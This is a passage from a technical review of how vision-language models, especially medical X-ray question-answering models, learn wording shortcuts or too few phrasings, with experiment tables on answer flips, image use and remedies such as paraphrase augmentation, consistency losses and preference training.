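A wording shortcut teaches a model a wrong rule, while training on too few phrasings leaves it without a rule for unfamiliar wordings. The single-phrasing version had to use the X-ray during training, because the same words came with "yes" as often as with "no". It may therefore do well when a user keeps to that phrasing. The model card doesn't give its accuracy for that phrasing, and the 66.8% probably averages over many others.

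Users of the tied version have no safe phrasing. If formal questions were paired with "no" in training, the model will miss findings when asked formally and raise false alarms when asked casually.

The accuracy figures are consistent with this argument. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the broad version is 25.3 points above chance. The single-phrasing version lost about a third of that advantage, and the tied version lost about two thirds. The tied version was as accurate as a model would be if it answered 68% of the questions from tone and the rest from the X-ray with the broad version's accuracy.

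A wording shortcut also spreads its errors unevenly among users. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that formal phrasing favours "no" in MedGemma-4B and casual phrasing favours "yes", so a clinician who asks formally and a patient who asks casually could get opposite errors from the same X-ray. Training on too few phrasings may also bias a model towards one answer when the wording is unfamiliar, but there is no particular reason for those errors to depend on tone.

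### How much of the damage appears with one phrasing

The main counterargument is that narrow phrasing alone causes most of the loss in consistency. The flip rate rose by 84 points from the broad version to the tied version, and 62 of those points appeared with the single phrasing. But that share varies greatly with the measure used. The last row below uses the laboratory's measure of how widely the margin spreads across phrasings.

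| Measure | Broad | Single-phrasing | Tied | Share of the total change already present with one phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 4.8% | 67.1% | 88.4% | 75% |
| Flip rate on unseen phrasings | 26.6% | 65.9% | 87.4% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 75.3% | 66.8% | 58.1% | 49% |
| Spread of the margin | 0.023 | 0.498 | 1.362 | 35% |

A flip rate can't exceed 100%, so the tied version had little room to do worse than 67.1%. The spread of the margin has no upper limit, and by that measure most of the damage appeared only in the tied version. But a wider spread does harm only if it changes an answer, so accuracy is probably the fairest of these measures.

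These shares are also calculated as if the correlation were the only difference between the tied version and the single-phrasing version, but the tied version must have had at least two phrasings, one formal and one casual. The model card calls both versions "narrow", which suggests that the tied one had fewer phrasings than the broad one, but it doesn't give the number.

The tied version flipped more than the single-phrasing version despite having more phrasings, so narrower coverage can't explain its extra flips. The comparison with the broad version is less clear, because coverage may have changed along with the correlation. Separating the two effects would require a fourth version with the same phrasings as the tied one, but with "yes" and "no" equally common for each. If its flip rate fell between those of the broad and single-phrasing versions, the correlation alone would account for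 21 to 84 points of the tied version's flip rate.

If tone matched the answer in every training question, the correlation between them was also much stronger than one would expect in ordinary data. In the earlier calculation, a cue that is right for 70% of examples leaves 84% of the initial push towards learning from the image, while one that is always right eventually leaves none. A moderate correlation might therefore do much less harm than a single phrasing. FlipLens has no versions with intermediate correlations to test this.

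Training on a single phrasing is an extreme case too. On SAIL Lab's leaderboard, leading general-purpose models typically flip on about one in ten of the hardest pairs. Even if the two measures differ, those models seem unlikely to have learned from data as narrow as either narrow version of FlipLens.

### Too few phrasings in larger models

It is easy to find specialist datasets with few phrasings. The original EndoVis18-VQA, a collection of questions about videos of kidney operations, has only 35 distinct questions. In *When to Trust the Answer*, Carlini, Pierantozzi and colleagues (2025) reworded all 35 but kept the images and answers the same. For example, "Where is clip applier located?" became "Where is the clip applier currently positioned within the surgical field?"

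The tests covered two specialised models trained on the original wordings and three general or medical models without that training. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how closely an answer's words match a reference answer. A perfect match scores 1.

| Model | Trained on the original questions? | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitVQA | Yes | 0.836 | 0.474 |
| SurgicalGPT | Yes | 0.620 | 0.373 |
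| Llama 3.2 | No | 0.239 | 0.201 |
| Qwen2.5 | No | 0.269 | 0.280 |
| MedGemma | No | 0.079 | 0.167 |

After the rewording, the two specialised models lost 40% or more of their scores, while the others changed much less in absolute terms. The specialised models still scored highest. By this measure, training on narrow phrasings was therefore better than no training on the task, though the measure also partly reflects familiarity with the expected form of an answer.

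The drop may not come only from training on too few phrasings. One question asks which organ the surgeons are operating on, and in videos of kidney operations the answer is presumably almost always the kidney. A model could learn to give that answer from the exact words, then fail to recognise the question when it is reworded. Some of the new questions may also differ in meaning, since the "state" of a pair of forceps is not quite the same as the "function currently being performed" by it.

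Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) test coverage more cleanly in *Investigating the Scaling Effect of Instruction Templates for Training Multimodal Language Model*. They trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on the same 665,000 examples, varying the number of question templates from 10 to 15,000. A template is the text around a question, such as "Select from the following choices". They made the templates by writing 24 sentence patterns with blanks and filling each blank from a list of synonyms. A pattern with three blanks and ten synonyms for each gives 1,000 templates.

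The program chose templates at random, so this widened coverage without deliberately pairing any template with an answer. The researchers then tested the models with 25 handwritten templates that the program could not generate. The table shows the models' results averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Training templates | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst template |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original data | 48.6% | 14.2 points |
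| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5,000 | 54.6% | 6.5 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Original data | 53.8% | 11.0 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100 | 56.4% | 8.6 points |

The accuracy gains of 6.0 and 2.6 points are smaller than the 8.5-point gap between FlipLens's broad and single-phrasing versions. They are probably also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose 5,000 and 100 templates after those numbers scored best on only 100 questions from each of the same benchmarks. Still, the gains suggest that coverage matters in full-size models too.

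Average accuracy rose and then fell as the number of templates grew, and the larger model peaked much earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models need fewer templates, though they compared only two models. Their templates also leave the question itself unchanged, so the experiment can't show how many phrasings of a question about an enlarged heart a model needs.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, studied coverage in four text-only models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Training with several templates for each task generally beat training with one, and the first few added templates helped most. The advantage was larger on templates seen in training than on new ones. In FlipLens, the gap between the broad and single-phrasing versions likewise shrinks from 62 to 39 points on unseen phrasings. Sadrieh's models with several templates also trained for more steps,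 but initial tests found no benefit from longer training.

Two of Sadrieh's other results are reasons to be cautious about FlipLens. The smaller models' answers varied several times as much across templates as the larger models' did, so a model as small as FlipLens may exaggerate the effect of narrow coverage. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters also scored 19.5 points lower when trained on templates that had performed poorly than when trained on the first template listed for each task. If the single-phrasing version of FlipLens was trained on the same phrasing in all eight runs, its 67.1% could partly reflect an unlucky choice of phrasing.

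### What happens as models grow

Shaib and colleagues' work on sentence patterns allows the two problems to be compared at three model sizes. They trained OLMo-2 models on facts written in sentence patterns that depended on the type of fact. They then tested the models with a new sentence structure, which measures the effect of training on too few phrasings, and with the pattern used for another type of fact, which measures something close to the effect of a wording shortcut.

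| Model size | Trained wording | New sentence structure | Another type's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 84% | 40% |

The loss from a new structure shrank from 40 points in the smallest model to 10 in the largest. The loss from a misleading pattern was 51, 41 and 54 points, so it didn't shrink. If vision-language models behave the same way, FlipLens's small size makes coverage gaps look worse compared with shortcuts than they would in a large model.

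However, the test was harder than it may appear. The researchers wrote every sentence in neutral terms, such as one thing having "a fundamental association" with another, so that the words wouldn't reveal the type of fact. That left the pattern as the main clue to whether the answer to a question about a person should be, say, a nationality or an occupation. It was reasonable for a model to use the pattern this way, and switching patterns removed information it needed.

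Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models for the effect. They asked OLMo-2-7B to classify posts by sentiment, replacing words in the instructions with synonyms. It was right for 85% of prompts based on familiar templates and 48% of those based on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 33%.

This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know which templates each model had trained on. They counted a template as familiar for a given post if the model had answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A template that failed once is likely to fail again after a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever caused the first failure. Of these models, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on the dataset.

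### Form cues in real training data

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Chunky Post-Training* that strong form cues also arise by accident. They studied Tülu 3, a text-only assistant whose developers published its roughly 940,000 training examples. The examples come from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour.

One of the datasets teaches the model to correct false assumptions. About 250 of its questions ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and each answer rejects the claim. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

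To test whether false claims in the training data were making models reject true facts, the researchers trained models with different numbers of false claims and of true claims answered correctly. Removing false claims or adding true ones made the models reject fewer true facts, and all the models still rejected over 90% of false ones. Adding true claims in the same form barely widens the range of phrasings, so the improvement must come mainly from weakening the correlation between that form and rejection.

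The experiment also bears on whether FlipLens's tie was unrealistically strong. The 250 questions make up less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's data, but rejection was the answer to all of them. So a correlation can be negligible across a whole dataset but nearly perfect for one way of asking. Combining datasets makes this more likely, because each one has its own style. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in a single dataset of programming problems. The model sometimes responds to elaborate language with unwanted code.

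In more than 100,000 training examples, the answer to a two-part mathematics problem ended with "I hope it is correct". These examples made up 93% of the problems in that form. Models trained without the phrase never produced it. When the researchers mixed examples with and without it, how often the models used it depended on the mixture. Varying the correlation between tone and answer in the same way would show at what point a wording shortcut becomes more harmful than training on a single phrasing.

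Some of these habits also reduced accuracy. The researchers rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its performance fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had not been trained on those tasks, barely changed.

Murray and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same examples at this stage. All three picked up the cues, the smallest most consistently. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, strengthened some cues and weakened others.

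Researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Does 2+5=7?" 20 times, and it answered "no" every time. When they asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" 20 times, it never answered "no". They found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error, and Anthropic hasn't published the model's training data, so the cause could be a wording shortcut, too few phrasings in training, or something else.

### Shortcuts that paraphrasing doesn't reveal

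FlipLens compares a coverage gap with a form cue, both of which paraphrasing can expose, but paraphrasing can't expose a content cue. Suppose a fourth version had learned to answer "yes" to every question about an effusion and "no" to every question about a pneumothorax. On FlipLens's balanced test, its flip rate would be 0% and its accuracy 50%, making it more consistent than the broad version but less accurate than the tied one. If the test had the same correlation as the training data, this version could score 100% on both accuracy and consistency without using the X-rays. LLaVA-Rad came close to this on PadChest.

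Even a form cue can go unnoticed if all the paraphrases have a similar tone. A hospital that tests a model only with questions from its radiologists might see it answer "no" very consistently, and discover the problem only when patients start using it.

Flips and errors are therefore different kinds of harm. Sadanandan and Behzadan make the same point about MedGemma-4B, which flipped often but answered 78.7% of the PadChest questions correctly. The example is a poor one because always answering "yes" would have scored slightly higher, and their other paper reports a much lower accuracy for what appears to be the same model and questions.

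FlipLens gives better evidence that the two failures call for different tests. The margin predicted which answers would flip when the question was reworded better than comparing answers to several paraphrases did, though that comparison takes more runs (AUROC 0.62 to 0.79). But the margin was no better than chance at identifying answers that ignored the image (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52), because the model could be just as confident whether or not it relied on the X-ray. Running the model again with another patient's X-ray raised the AUROC to between 0.83 and 0.91.

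## What reduces reliance on wording, and what does it cost?

Training a model on paraphrases paired with correct answers has cut flips by 40% to 70%, with little or no loss of accuracy on the small tests used so far. Getting a model to rely more on the image is harder. Few studies measure flips, image use and accuracy together, so a remedy that improves one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

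### Changing the training data

Balanced image pairs, like those in VQA v2, remove both content cues and form cues if every question has a pair, but they don't close a coverage gap. In practice, some questions have no pair. Agrawal and colleagues found that a model given only the questions still answered 67.95% of the yes/no questions in VQA v2 correctly, compared with 79.05% in the first version.

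Paraphrase augmentation adds rewordings of the training questions and keeps the images and answers the same. It is the natural remedy for a coverage gap. In the FlipLens experiment, the model trained on every available paraphrase flipped its answers far less than the one trained on a single phrasing. But augmentation can't remove a content cue. If 90% of the questions about effusions have the answer "yes", 90% still will after every question has five paraphrases.

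Whether paraphrasing removes a form cue depends on which paraphrases are added. In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 formal questions about cardiomegaly had the answer "no", and 90 of the 100 casual ones had the answer "yes".

| Paraphrases added | Formal questions with answer "no" | Casual questions with answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| One in the same tone for every question | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
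| One in the other tone for a random half of the questions | 95 of 150 (63%) | 95 of 150 (63%) |
| One in the other tone for every question | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The second row has twice as many wordings as the first, but the cue is just as strong. The cue disappears only in the last row, where tone and answer are independent. Picking the tone at random each time the model trains on an example would have the same effect on average.

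If a language model writes the paraphrases, it shouldn't receive the answers, because it might word questions whose answer is "yes" differently from those whose answer is "no", much as Gemini revealed the correct options in the driving questions.

### Removing questions that need no video

Another approach is to remove the training questions that a model can answer from text alone. *Watch Before You Answer* applies this to the Video-R1-260K training set. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini each question and any answer options without the visual input, and kept the 181,710 questions (69%) it got wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these by reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on three video benchmarks by the number of frames the model received from each video.

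| Frames | Before training | Supervised training only | Reinforcement learning, all questions | Reinforcement learning, filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| 32 | 56.1% | 53.2% | 53.9% | 58.5% |
| 64 | 57.2% | 55.1% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

The filtered model beat the one trained on all the questions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, but about half or more of that gap arose because training on all the questions made the model worse. The filtered model beat the original model by 2.2 to 2.4 points. Its accuracy also rose by 1.6 to 3.2 points on benchmark questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer from text, and it improved slightly on two image benchmarks. The researchers did not measure flips.

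Filtering may not explain the whole gap. The results for the full collection come from Video-R1, an existing model that was warmed up with supervised training before reinforcement learning, while the paper describes only reinforcement learning for its own model. The supervised version in the table scores well below the original model, so the warm-up could account for much of the gap.

The filter is also crude and may have discarded many good questions. If every question had four options, GPT-5-mini would answer 25% correctly by guessing, and the filter removed only 30.9%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 69% of the collection, which would have shown how much the choice of questions mattered.

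GPT-5-mini can identify questions that can be answered by common sense alone, such as what happens to a cookie when someone decorates it (it becomes more colourful). Finding correlations specific to the dataset would require training a text-only model on part of it, as in the Test-set Stress-Test.

### Training for consistency and accuracy together

Developers can also change what training rewards. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B on 500 questions about Boston X-rays, each paired with a paraphrase. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a set of added parameters, called adapters. They put the adapters in layers 15 to 19, around the layer where they had found Feature 3818. The adapters have 4.38 million parameters, about 0.1% of the model's total.

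Let p be the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" given the original question, q its probabilities given the paraphrase, and y the correct answer. The loss has two parts:

L = L_consistency + λ L_accuracy

L_consistency = ½ [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)]

L_accuracy = −log p(y) − log q(y)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the researchers set λ to 1. With only two answers, the consistency loss simplifies to half the difference in the probability of "yes" times the difference in the margins:

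L_consistency = ½ (p_yes − q_yes)(m − m′)

For the effusion question, the margin fell by 9.375, from 8.75 to −0.625, so this is ½ × 0.651 × 9.375, or about 3.05. If the patient does have an effusion, the accuracy loss is about 1.05, and nearly all of it comes from the paraphrase.

The consistency loss doesn't include the correct answer y, so a model that gives both questions a margin of 8.75 for every patient, even those with healthy lungs, has a consistency loss of zero. When the researchers trained with this loss alone, the model soon answered "yes" to everything and its accuracy fell to chance. The accuracy loss rules out this solution, because it is about 17.5 when the model gives a margin of 8.75 on both questions about a patient without an effusion.

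The combined loss worked much better. The adapters had not trained on any X-rays from PadChest, and the PadChest test set has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

| Test set | | Flip rate | Average shift in margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, 158 questions | Before | 14.6% | 1.63 | 84.2% |
| | After | 4.4% | 0.33 | 82.3% |
| PadChest, 250 questions | Before | 13.6% | 1.08 | 66.4% |
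| | After | 7.8% | 0.35 | 69.4% |

On the Boston questions, flips fell from 23 to 7 and correct answers from 133 to 130. The loss of three correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the test is too small to rule out a real loss of several points.

The experiment doesn't show how much the consistency loss contributed. The accuracy loss trains the model to give the correct answer to both wordings, so using it alone would be ordinary paraphrase augmentation. The researchers report that giving the accuracy loss more weight made the model less consistent, which suggests that the consistency loss helped. However, they don't report results for a model trained on the accuracy loss alone.

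### Where to put the adapters

Feature 3818 turned out to be a poor guide to where the adapters should go. The researchers compared three positions on 355 validation questions.

| Layers with adapters | Average shift in margin | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | 63% |

They suggest that early adapters prevent sensitivity to wording from developing, while later ones have to correct it. In any case, the layer where researchers can observe a problem isn't necessarily the best place to fix it.

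The advantage of the early layers is less certain than the table suggests. All three positions eliminated flips on these questions, so the ranking depends only on the margins. A model could shrink its shifts by 80% by shrinking all its margins by 80%, which would not change any answers. The comparison may also have been uneven, since the parameter counts for the other two positions imply that adapters in eleven layers should have added about 9.6 million parameters, but the paper lists 4.8 million.

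Adding adapters to more layers is not necessarily better. In the April version of PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan compare MedGemma-4B with two versions that have adapters.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR accuracy | MIMIC-CXR flips | PadChest accuracy | PadChest flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 88.3% | 6.7% | 59.0% | 13.1% |
| Adapters in five layers | 89.9% | 4.2% | 82.1% | 7.5% |
| Adapters in all 34 layers | 84.3% | 3.3% | 40.0% | 10.3% |

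They conclude that the version with adapters in all layers probably memorised patterns in the text. But the PadChest accuracies may be unreliable. GPT-5-mini scored only 5.6% on the 500 hardest PadChest questions, although it changed its answer on just 8.7% of paraphrases. Such a low score on yes/no questions could occur if nearly all the recorded answers were "yes" and GPT-5-mini usually said "no". If the laboratory's earlier labelling error affected this table, the column measures how often each model says "yes", and the rise from 59.0% to 82.1% is not an improvement. The balanced set of 250 questions, where accuracy rose by 3 points, is more reliable evidence.

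Neither comparison measures image use. In the separate test that removed the X-rays, adapters made MedGemma-4B's stable answers less dependent on the image but had the opposite effect on LLaVA-Rad. The combined loss doesn't directly reward using the image, so if the training questions contain a content cue, a model can satisfy both parts of the loss by learning that cue.

### Rewarding a change of answer

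Zafar and colleagues tried to reward image use directly when they trained CORAL, their version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each training image, they found a hard negative, which is a very similar image with a different recorded answer. The model answered the same question about both images and received the reward

r = 1 [answer to the real image is correct] + 0.5 × 1 [the two answers differ]

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A correct answer that changes with the image earns 1.5, a correct answer that stays the same earns 1, and a wrong answer that changes earns 0.5.

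CORAL's accuracy on 400 medical questions was 6.7 points higher than the original model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 12.5. Accuracy rose 15 points on one benchmark but fell 5 on another. The researchers acknowledge that their training and test data come from overlapping benchmarks. Two other versions, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, did not improve significantly.

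The effect on image use is mixed. CORAL gave the same answer to real and scrambled images more often than the original model did. But the share of questions answered wrongly with the real image and correctly with the scrambled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%, which the researchers count as a reduction in "visual hallucination".

Part of that fall must come from CORAL changing its answers less often. The difference in accuracy between real and scrambled images equals the share of questions answered correctly only with the real image minus the share answered correctly only with the scrambled one. The first share was therefore 12.8 + 14.0 = 26.8% for the original model and 16.5 + 6.0 = 22.5% for CORAL. Both shares were smaller for CORAL, but the real image helped about 3.8 times as often as it hurt, up from 1.9 times for the original model.

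The reward doesn't depend on whether the model's answer for the second image is correct, which could explain why the results aren't better. When the correct answer is the same for both images, as can also happen in the researchers' swap test, a model gets a higher reward for answering wrongly about the second. Pairs like those in VQA v2 would avoid this, because people have answered the same question about both images.

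### Preferring the intact image

In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapt preference training for a similar purpose. Ordinary preference training compares two answers to the same question about the same image, and a model can sometimes tell the better one from the text alone. Their method, Image-DPO, keeps the question Q and answer A fixed and pairs an intact image I with a corrupted one I′. They make the corrupted image by blurring it, reducing it to coarse blocks or editing its content. The loss is

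−log σ [α P_now(A | Q, I) / P_before(A | Q, I) − α P_now(A | Q, I′) / P_before(A | Q, I′)]

where σ is the logistic function and α sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the answer more for the intact image than for the corrupted one. Making the answer more likely whatever the image shows doesn't help, because the two terms then rise together.

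They tested it on ViLP, a benchmark in which the usual answer to a question is wrong for two of its three images. For example, one picture shows a soccer ball in the shape of a cube. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the 600 unusual images rose from 29.67% to 34.17%, a gain of 27 correct answers. Its accuracy on the ordinary images rose too, from 71.33% to 75.00%, so it had not simply learned to avoid the usual answer.

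Ordinary preference training on the same generated questions reached 31.34%, and 31% when the researchers also corrupted the images. About three of the 4.5 points therefore seem to come from comparing images instead of answers. The gain is small compared with the remaining gap to people, who score 98.33% on the same questions. Another model, Cambrian-8B, improved from 8.67% to 20.83%, but some of that gain may come from following an instruction to answer in one word, which it had often lost points for ignoring.

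A model could also lower the loss by learning to rely less on blurry pictures, whatever they show. Corrupting an irrelevant part of the image as a control would help rule this out, as it did in the experiments with erased lesions.

### Reinforcement learning on harder questions

The largest gains in accuracy come from reinforcement learning on questions written to require the image. Singla and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model write several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. They trained a separate set of adapters on each of their four question types and left the image encoder unchanged.

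| Training and test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten from the original question | 22.2% | 39.3% |
| Built from simpler questions written together | 26.1% | 49.4% |
| Built from simpler questions written one at a time in a conversation | 34.0% | 60.7% |
| Written from the image alone | 21.5% | 39.3% |

The reward also covered answer format, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting. Each test had only 100 questions. The researchers consider a further test more informative because its 200 questions came from sources outside the training data. Accuracy on that test rose from 40.9% to 58.4% with the best adapters and to 48.6–52.6% with the others.

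They conclude that training reduced the model's reliance on text, but they report no test of the trained models without images. Other open models could answer very few of these questions without images, which makes a text shortcut less likely. The trained models could still have learned one, because the other models had not trained on the questions, and in the driving study the shortcut appeared only after training. Another reason for caution is that the accuracy of Zafar and colleagues' version trained on medical image questions rose much more without the images than with them.

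### Changes at the time of use

Two remedies need no training. The first rewrites every question to a fixed template before the model receives it, such as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which Sadanandan and Behzadan used in PSF-Med. The second suppresses Feature 3818 in MedGemma-4B by subtracting its whole contribution from the hidden state for every question. The table shows the effect on 4,407 questions from MIMIC-CXR.

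| Remedy | Flip rate | Accuracy | Text-only agreement | Swap sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Template | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% | 30.2% |
| Feature suppressed | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% | 32.4% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% | 33.1% |

This is one of the few experiments to report flips, image use and accuracy for the same model. Suppressing the feature removed almost a third of the flips and made the answers depend slightly more on the image. It also lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and increased computing time by less than 2%. On PadChest, suppression reduced the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%, and adding the template reduced it to 30.5%.

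Surprisingly, about 80% of the flips remained after questions were rewritten to fit the template. If the rewriting had turned every paraphrase of a question into exactly the same words, a model that always gives the same answer to the same input could never flip. The rewriting must therefore have left some differences, perhaps by keeping "collapsed lung" in one question and "pneumothorax" in another, or by failing on questions that don't fit the template. A list of synonyms for each finding might remove many more flips with almost no downside.

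Even perfect rewriting would only hide a form cue. If formal wording pushes MedGemma-4B towards "no", a formal template biases the answers to every user's questions in the same way, so nobody will see contradictory answers when the model misses a finding. Rewriting doesn't remove content cues either. A hospital that uses a template should test each candidate and compare how many findings the model misses and how many it wrongly reports.

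Suppressing the feature may also do more harm than measured, because the benchmark is designed to exclude "rule out" questions, on which suppression could cause errors.

### What VQA-CP taught the field

Researchers had already spent years on the same problem with older models, but they misjudged many of their remedies because they tested them on VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors). Agrawal and colleagues made this dataset by reshuffling the VQA data. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, such as all the questions beginning "What color is the" with the answer "white". They then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set, while making sure that nearly all the words in the test questions also appeared in training.

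On yes/no questions in the version made from VQA v2, MCB's accuracy fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model had learned the most common answer to each type of question, which was now usually wrong.

The researchers' own remedy, GVQA, used separate parts to recognise what is in the image and to identify what kind of answer the question requires. The part that processed the image didn't receive the question's opening words, so it couldn't learn which answer usually follows them. Some later methods trained a second model on the questions alone and used it to penalise the main model for relying on the wording, or to give less weight to questions that were easy to answer without the image. Others, including HINT and SCR, trained the model to be more sensitive to the parts of an image that people judged important.

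HINT and SCR raised the accuracy of UpDown, a standard model of the time, by 8 to 9 points. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the gain came from better use of the image. They repeated the training with random image regions in place of the ones people had chosen. They also tried applying a penalty to 1% of the training questions that uses no information about the image and pushes the scores of all answers towards zero.

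| Method | VQA-CP v2, training set | VQA-CP v2, test set | VQA v2, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, regions chosen by people | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, random regions | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, regions chosen by people | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, random regions | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |
| Penalty on all answers | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

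Random regions and the penalty both worked as well as the right regions. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods acted as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting its training data so closely. The model became less likely to give some of the usual answers, which helped on VQA-CP, where those answers were wrong, and hurt on VQA v2, where they were often right. The regions people chose did have some effect on what the model used, but the image region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three most relevant only 30% of the time for HINT and 20% for SCR.

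Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, identified a more basic problem with VQA-CP, where answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa. If "no" is correct for 90% of the training questions of one type and "yes" for 90% of the test questions, a method that learns the usual answer and gives the opposite scores 90% on that type without using any images. The paper shows that very simple tricks of this kind, including one that draws answers at random, beat the best published methods on some question types.

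Few researchers set out to exploit the reversal, but two common practices favoured methods that did. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many teams chose their settings using test-set scores. They also trained a new copy of the model on VQA v2 to show that their method did not harm performance on ordinary data. Answers in VQA v2 are more evenly balanced, so the new copy had little to reverse and the harm did not show.

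Training a model to use particular image regions may still help despite these two critiques, which share several authors. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that the older experiments had another flaw. The software that converted images into features often missed the relevant object, so the models could not have used it. When they corrected for this, the methods were much more effective.

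A test of any remedy for reliance on wording should also detect a model that has learned the opposite link between wording and answers. One could test the same trained model on three sets of chest X-ray questions, in which formal wording goes with "no" and casual wording with "yes" 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. A model that answers "no" to formal questions and "yes" to casual ones would score 90%, 50% and 10%. A model that has learned the reverse would score 10%, 50% and 90%, and would look excellent if tested only on the third set. A model that reads the X-rays should score about the same on all three.
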